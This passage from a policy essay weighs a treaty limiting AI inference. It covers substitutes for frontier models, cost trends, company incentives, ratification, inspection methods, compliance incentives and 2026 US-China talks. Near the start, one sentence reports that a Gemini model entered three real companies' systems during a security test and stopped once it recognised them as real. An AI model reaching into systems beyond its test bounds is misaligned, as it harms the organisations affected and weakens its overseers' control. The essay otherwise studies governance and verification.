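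Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could also run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small open models to do well on tests, so the lag in practical use could be longer.

An older model is a safe substitute only if it is itself safe. Google confirmed in 2026 that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would leave existing models in use, but they accept that this works only if states act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. After that, states would also have to control inference, with more invasive inspections, and they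 could not recall downloaded copies of an open model.

### More efficient software and chips

Better software and chips let users do the same work with less computing. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27 per cent on a difficult mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

Estimates of the general trend in inference costs vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at a factor of 13. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list price per token, at constant quality,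 fell by only about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months.

Much of the difference comes from which models the estimates track. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest models that reach a given level of ability. If a treaty limits users to an older level, they can choose the cheapest model that reaches it, so the faster estimates fit that case better. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but had the necessary data for only a few models.

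Greater efficiency lowers the economic cost to users of a ceiling on computing, but it also weakens the ceiling. If a dangerous task needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s today, the maximum speed that Aguirre would allow, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, then in a year the task will need only a third of the permitted speed.

| Years from now | Speed needed for the same job (FLOP/s) | Approximate number of H100 chips |
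|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 100,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3,700 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 410 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |

Nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving at that rate for ten years, but even three years of it would leave the original ceiling 27 times too high. States could offset the improvement by lowering a national ceiling by two-thirds each year. Ordinary users would then get no more work out of their computers than they did at the start, so efficiency gains would no longer reduce the treaty's economic cost to them.

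Scher and colleagues' limit on training has the same problem, and they expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. This would protect the limit, but it would also stop some of the improvements that make a limit easier to accept.

A ceiling would still slow progress in the most advanced systems for a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. With cost held fixed, scores on one science test improved only about half as fast. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

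Without a ceiling, greater efficiency is unlikely to reduce total computing. Nvidia reported that token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May 2026 while use accelerated, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months*. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, grew from about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 to over 31 trillion by late May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

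### People and ordinary software

People did most of this work until recently, but they cost much more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that on tasks at the edge of leading models' ability, where they succeed half the time, an attempt by a model costs about 3 per cent as much as paying a person. That excludes the time spent checking the model's work and redoing its failures. There may also be too few people. Epoch AI calculates that the computing now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If a treaty stopped those agents, much of their work would not get done.

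Ordinary programs can replace AI where requests are predictable. In the home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues studied, the software met several requests with a ready-made recipe, so no model had to write new code. Firms that use AI for routine sorting or form-filling could often use fixed programs instead, but such programs can't draft a contract or find a new fault in someone else's code.

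### Different dangers need different substitutes

The best substitute depends on what states fear. In the table, misuse means people using AI to do serious harm, such as making a weapon. Loss of control means AI systems acting against people's wishes in ways people can't stop.

| Substitute | Does it give most of the service? | Does it avoid misuse? | Does it avoid loss of control? | Does it avoid job losses? |
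|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialised models | For routine steps | If they lack dangerous knowledge | Probably | No |
| Older general models | For most current uses | Only if they were already safe | Only if people could control them | No |
| More efficient software and chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| People and ordinary software | At a much higher cost, or for simple tasks | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

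A limit on total computing does little to prevent misuse, because a single answer may be enough to help someone make a weapon. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who make them. Cheap open models serve most users well, but they are a poor substitute when the goal is to prevent misuse, because users can remove their safeguards.

Loss of control is more likely with systems that plan over long periods or carry out AI research themselves. Narrow models, with a person making the main decisions, would be a reasonable replacement for these systems. The arrangement Gu and Lin tested would not help much, because it saves money by giving routine work to a weaker model but still uses the strongest model to direct the work.

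The two conditions conflict when the risk is job losses, because any software that does most of the work for less than a person's wage also threatens that person's job. A government that limited inference to protect employment would want firms to hire people instead, even though that costs more.

### Who would profit from the change?

DuPont and ICI came to accept a ban on CFCs partly because they could sell the replacements. AI developers have less to gain from selling replacements for their best models, because the replacements are cheap and many companies can offer them. In Gu and Lin's tests, a million tokens of output cost $10 from GPT-6.1-Sol and $1.25 from the 27-billion-parameter model, which customers can also run on their own machines. Gundlach and colleagues expect sellers of open models to charge little more than the cost of the chips.

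The leading developers also need their sales to grow enormously. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates that to justify their valuations in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion a year in ten years, depending on profit margins and the return that investors demand. Anthropic also has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. It must pay roughly 80 per cent of that, or about $41 billion a year, even if a treaty stops it from using the capacity.

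A limit on training would affect the developers differently. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Training, research and free users accounted for most of the rest. A pause in training would cut the company's training spending without reducing its current sales, as long as its rivals paused too. If only the developers of closed models stopped, open models could catch up in about four months at their recent pace.

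Cloud companies could gain or lose from a limit on inference, depending on its form. If a treaty blocked new data centres, the owners of existing ones could charge more, much as CFC producers stood to profit from quotas. Shortages have already raised prices. Asianet Newsable reports that customers are renewing contracts for Nvidia's older chips at up to twice the original price. But if the treaty limited how much existing data centres could run, their owners could lose revenue and would still have to repay their loans. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság. The Straits Times' *‘All of this is going to pass’* reports that bonds issued by CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on AI, fell that October to levels that usually signal distress.

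Chip makers would probably lose under either kind of limit, since both reduce demand for new chips. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by autumn 2026. Its best hope of a new market would be selling chips that the treaty required. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends early work on chips that can run models but not train them, and on secure devices that report what a chip is doing. If every data centre had to buy new chips, Nvidia could profit as DuPont did. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one such device to existing chips, which would make the market much smaller.

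### What the companies have said

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. OpenAI acknowledged that month that the industry could not safely keep scaling up at full speed indefinitely, because it had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed, telling CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else".

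Amodei's proposal concerned how fast developers make models more capable, not how much customers may use existing models. Anthropic later postponed the training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Such a delay is risky for a company in a close race, but it costs far less than turning customers away. Musk announced no change to his own companies' plans. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the asset manager Invesco, doubted how serious the developers were and expected the use of computing to keep growing even if they slowed down.

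Other critics suspect that large developers want rules that hold back their competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google Brain, said in 2023 that some big technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the California safety law his company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

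An exemption based on revenue protects small companies, but a limit on training could still favour the current leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all Chinese open models, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would stop the makers of these models from training another on that scale, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling the better models they already have. However, the leaders would also have to stop large training runs, and the proposal comes from a research institute rather than a developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic supported a strict limit on inference, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation than if they supported a limit on training, because a strict inference limit would directly reduce their sales.

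## Would states ratify a limit on AI inference, and would they keep to it?

A limit on AI inference could work with far fewer members than a climate treaty, because a few countries control the equipment. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The chips and their memory come mostly from Taiwan and South Korea, and the only other memory maker is American. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined the United States and China, other countries would have nowhere to buy the best new chips.

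Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not ratify a United Nations treaty in the ordinary way. Diplomats have worked around this before, for example by admitting Taiwan to the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific under the name Chinese Taipei. But China claims the island and would closely examine any clause that let Taiwan join a limit on AI inference in a similar way.

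In the United States, a limit that binds private companies would probably need either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an ordinary law. Before Kyoto, senators demanded that a climate treaty limit China too and do no serious harm to the American economy. An inference treaty could meet the first condition, but it would struggle to meet the second if a freeze cost anything near the high estimate of 10 per cent of GDP in its third year. In China, the legislature ratifies treaties, but the party leadership makes the decision.

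### What could the rivals offer each other?

Money can compensate states for many of their losses. South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales, which accountants can estimate. A country that makes neither chips nor models would lose the use of new services, and cheap access to the permitted models might be enough to persuade it to ratify.

Paying a rival for lost military or economic advantage is harder, but possible in principle. Suppose two states are racing to build the most powerful AI. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and racing also exposes each to a danger with an expected loss of 3. One state has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If they race, this favourite can expect to gain 1 (7 − 3 − 3) and the other state to lose 7 (3 − 7 − 3). A limit that kept them level and removed the danger would give both 0. The favourite would lose 1 by signing and the other state would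 gain 7, so any payment to the favourite between 1 and 7 would leave both better off.

In this example the leading country has to be paid, whereas the ozone treaty's fund paid poorer countries. The bargain also requires both sides to agree on who is ahead. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 1 from racing, so both want a payment and neither will make one. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A president who thinks this, and thinks his country is well ahead, would ask a very high price. But if the expected loss from the danger in the example rose above 4, even the leading country would gain by signing without a payment.

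A treaty that froze both countries' current positions would preserve the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, so China would ask for compensation. Extra time to comply helped developing countries accept the ozone treaty, but it would let China catch up before the limit applied, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to that. Offering better American chips as compensation would also be difficult, because a chip supplied for permitted inference can also run a forbidden model, whereas a refrigerator factory can't easily go back to CFCs with machines built for the new chemicals.

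Sharing revenue would give China a continuing reason to comply, as shares of the sealskins did for Canada and Japan. If China received 15 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the same share as in the seal treaty, it would get roughly $16 billion to $20 billion a year. That is more than twice the ozone fund's total budget since 1991, and Congress would be very unlikely to approve it. But it is only about 0.1 per cent of Chinese GDP, which is little compensation to a government that expects AI to decide wars. Payments could probably persuade most other countries to join, but the United States and China would need equal restrictions, and each would need some assurance that the other was complying.

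### Refusing chips to outsiders

An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's trade ban by forbidding members to sell advanced chips, the memory those chips use, or chipmaking machines to non-members. This would be a severe threat to countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which import all their AI chips. It would threaten China less, because American export rules already deny it the best chips and the Dutch government has long refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines there.

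Chips also last for years, whereas a country that used CFCs in spray cans or solvents needed a constant supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which China owns at least 1.12 million. A state could buy many more during the treaty negotiations. A ban on new sales would therefore put little pressure at first on a state that stayed outside the treaty and already had a large stock, though the pressure would grow as its chips aged and newer ones improved.

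China is also developing its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it may buy under licence, and that its chip industry was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has an interest in saying that American controls work, but if he is right, a ban could still slow China for some time. America's leverage will shrink as Chinese factories improve.

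A state that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad, and the United States has begun to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

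The rule makes suppliers ask who the customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but a company must file a notice to claim the exemption.

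Treaty members could copy much of this, but the United States would have to promise to relax its export controls for members to make them a reason to join. Countries could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining, whereas China can do nothing to escape the American rule. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already allows partial access, capping sales of certain chips to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. A treaty could raise that share in steps as inspectors confirmed compliance, but each step would add to the computing China could use if it later broke the treaty.

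### Telling permitted computing from forbidden

Inspectors can identify a banned chemical from a sample, but a chip running a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. How much inspectors need to know depends on the limit. For a national ceiling, they mainly have to count chips and measure how heavily the chips are used. For a ban on certain models, they must find out which model is running, and for a speed ceiling, they must decide which calculations belong to the same system.

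One method that Koopmanschap and Barten list is to repeat some of the declared work. Suppose a data centre declares that it ran a permitted model on a million requests last week, and keeps a record of each request and answer. Inspectors choose 300 at random and run them again on a computer they trust. If 1 per cent of the records were false, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They then compare the total declared work with readings from power and network meters, to see whether that work accounts for everything the chips did.

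This test reveals customers' requests to the inspectors, and the trusted computer needs a copy of the developer's weights. Neither government would readily give a rival's inspectors access to the requests or the weights. The test also confirms only which model ran, not what it was used for. If a treaty allowed a model to be used for ordinary programming but not for designing more powerful AI, requests for either purpose would pass.

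Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect resident inspectors, cameras, meters and secure chips together to prevent violations in monitored buildings, since inspectors could shut a building down if doubts remained. Their analysis covers technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and political objections. Finding undeclared chips is harder, especially in small facilities. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent, although it looked only for large ones.

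Armed forces are another difficulty. The American military announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, and it would surely ask for its computing to be exempt. Congress let the president claim a similar exemption from chemical weapons inspections. If military data centres were exempt, each government could legally use them to do what the treaty forbids companies to do.

### A breach with lasting effects

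When Chinese factories secretly made CFC-11, the government closed them and emissions fell back. A breach of a limit on AI inference may be impossible to reverse, because the offender could keep whatever it had learned or built.

In the three-state treaty described at the start, a member that complies gains 1 a year. A member that secretly cheats gains 4 a year until the others find out, and nothing after that. Over ten years, a member gains 10 by complying and 8 by cheating for two years, so complying is the better choice. But if two years of cheating also bring a lasting lead worth 1 a year from then on, the cheat gains 16. If inspectors catch it within six months, before it has a lead, it gains at most 2. Quick detection therefore matters more than severe punishment, because the others probably could not credibly impose a penalty large enough to outweigh a permanent lead.

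Nobody knows how long such a lead would last. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only four months, which suggests that rivals catch up quickly. The danger is greater if AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors, since a small lead could then grow. Even a state that intends to comply may keep forbidden models ready in case the other side cheats, which would look suspicious if inspectors found them.

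### Leaving, or letting the limit lapse

Finke recommends a fixed initial period of five years for a limit on AI training. If the members could not agree by then on conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

He chose four months because builders have completed a very large data centre in about that time, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. The period is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements for which he cites data. But an inference limit would leave members with data centres full of chips that they were not fully using, and they could raise their inference the day the notice expired. The others might have had four months' warning, but they could have used it only to prepare to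 do the same. A notice period would protect members better if they had to remove their surplus chips or disable them in a way that takes months to undo.

Exit clauses make treaties easier to join, and important states use them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited battleships since the 1920s. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, although many members dispute that its withdrawal was lawful. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences that the treaty forbade. Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if every state able to build advanced AI had joined. It would be difficult to persuade the US Senate to accept that, and a state that feared falling behind but could not leave openly might cheat.

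Members would also have to know when the danger had passed. One condition Finke considers is a period without serious AI incidents. He assumes that companies could keep selling today's AI, so incidents would still provide some evidence about its safety. Under a strict inference limit, people would use AI less, so a fall in incidents would be weaker evidence that heavier use was safe.

### Would fear of catastrophe be enough?

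A government that expected unlimited inference to lead to disaster would accept a cost of a few per cent of GDP to prevent it. If it saw a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything the country produces, even a cost of 3 per cent of GDP a year, WEFA's pessimistic forecast for Kyoto, would be less than the expected loss. Nuclear weapons offer some precedent. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and that governments later accepted nuclear inspections of a kind they had never allowed before.

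Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of a catastrophe makes people cooperate. They had 400 German students play in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then decided how many chips to buy.

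With a known threshold of 150, every player has a reason to contribute. If each buys 15 chips, each pays €6 and receives €7.50. A player who backs out saves €6 but causes the group to miss the threshold and loses €15. In the two versions with a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each bought far less than promised. Whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20 made no significant difference.

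In the other two versions the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel set it after the players had paid, so each chip after the hundredth reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to every player, and the chip's ordinary benefit raised the total to €0.20. The group therefore gained €2 from a €1 chip, but the buyer got back only €0.20. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of the 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. Players proposed higher targets than when they knew the threshold, but bought only about half as many chips.

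*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied the width of the range, with ten groups for each version. Its theory predicts cooperation only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer (15 ÷ (1 − 0.05)).

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | The other groups |
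|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | Missed the threshold |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | At least a 30% chance of avoiding it |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | No chance |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | No chance |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | One had a 7% chance, the rest none |

The results in the top and bottom rows are identical to those of 2012, so the two studies probably share some groups. The sharp change between a range of 10 and a range of 20 is new and fits the theory well.

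The same formula gives some support to the view that fear could be enough. A loss of more than €95 would justify buying every chip needed, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Having fewer players would also help. If two players each had the stakes of five students, each would face a loss of €75 and receive €0.25 per chip, and the dividing line would move from 15.8 to exactly 100. An AI treaty depends mainly on two governments, each with an enormous amount to lose. The experiments did not test larger losses or fewer players, but both are reasons not to assume that AI negotiations would turn out like climate talks.

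However, uncertainty about AI is much wider than the uncertainty the students faced. The training limits in Miotti's draft treaty and in *A Narrow Path* differ by a factor of a thousand, and better software keeps lowering the level at which training becomes dangerous. The students all knew that a threshold existed, whereas many officials doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Also, no student gained an advantage over the others by letting the group fail.

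Fear is therefore most likely to work if the two governments agree on a danger sign that both can measure, such as an AI system completing a particular test. A vaguer fear may still help, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

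The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, though neither is known to have proposed limiting inference. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange could in time help them agree on a danger sign.

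Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

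China's public position is favourable but general. Its state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's call does not commit China to any limit on computing.

Trump said after the summit that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If the value of inference would otherwise double every year, a freeze would forgo about $550 billion over three years by the low estimate of what inference is worth today, and more than $5 trillion by the high estimate. Trump also opposes "globalist regulation", and Bessent insists that the United States must stay ahead. The American rule on rented computing took effect on the day the two leaders met, and Bessent's department helped to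 write it, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.

In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited data-centre construction in the November midterm elections, though mainly because of noise and pollution. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

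### Predictions

Chan's judgement seems right for a limit that would keep inference below customer demand. There is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that both the United States and China ratify such a limit by the end of 2030. An agreement on monitoring has a better chance because it would cost much less. Compliance would depend on where the computing takes place, since companies with well-known data centres have more to lose by cheating than a government with a secret one.

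| If… | Then probably… | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments still treat AI mainly as a race | They do not ratify a strict inference limit by 2030 | Either leader asks the legislature to approve a ceiling below current use |
| A treaty requires monitoring but stops no current use | Both could ratify within three years of starting talks | Either refuses inspectors even for commercial data centres |
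| Both agree on a measurable danger sign and believe it is near | They accept a costly limit without large payments to each other | Both acknowledge the sign and carry on past it |
| The United States, China and the chip-making countries ratify, with a ban on chip sales to outsiders | Most other states join within five years | Large chip importers stay out and still obtain enough computing |
| Inspectors monitor all declared data centres | Companies mostly comply, and the serious breaches occur in military or undeclared facilities | Inspectors repeatedly find large breaches at declared commercial sites |
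| A strict ceiling lasts more than five years while demand keeps growing | A leading state leaves or wins a looser limit | Both rivals renew the ceiling without loosening it |

The prediction about a shared danger sign is the least certain, because it rests on experiments with students and on a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone had seen. An AI accident that frightened both governments might lead to a treaty, or it might convince each that it had to get ahead of the other, especially if they disagreed about whose system caused it.
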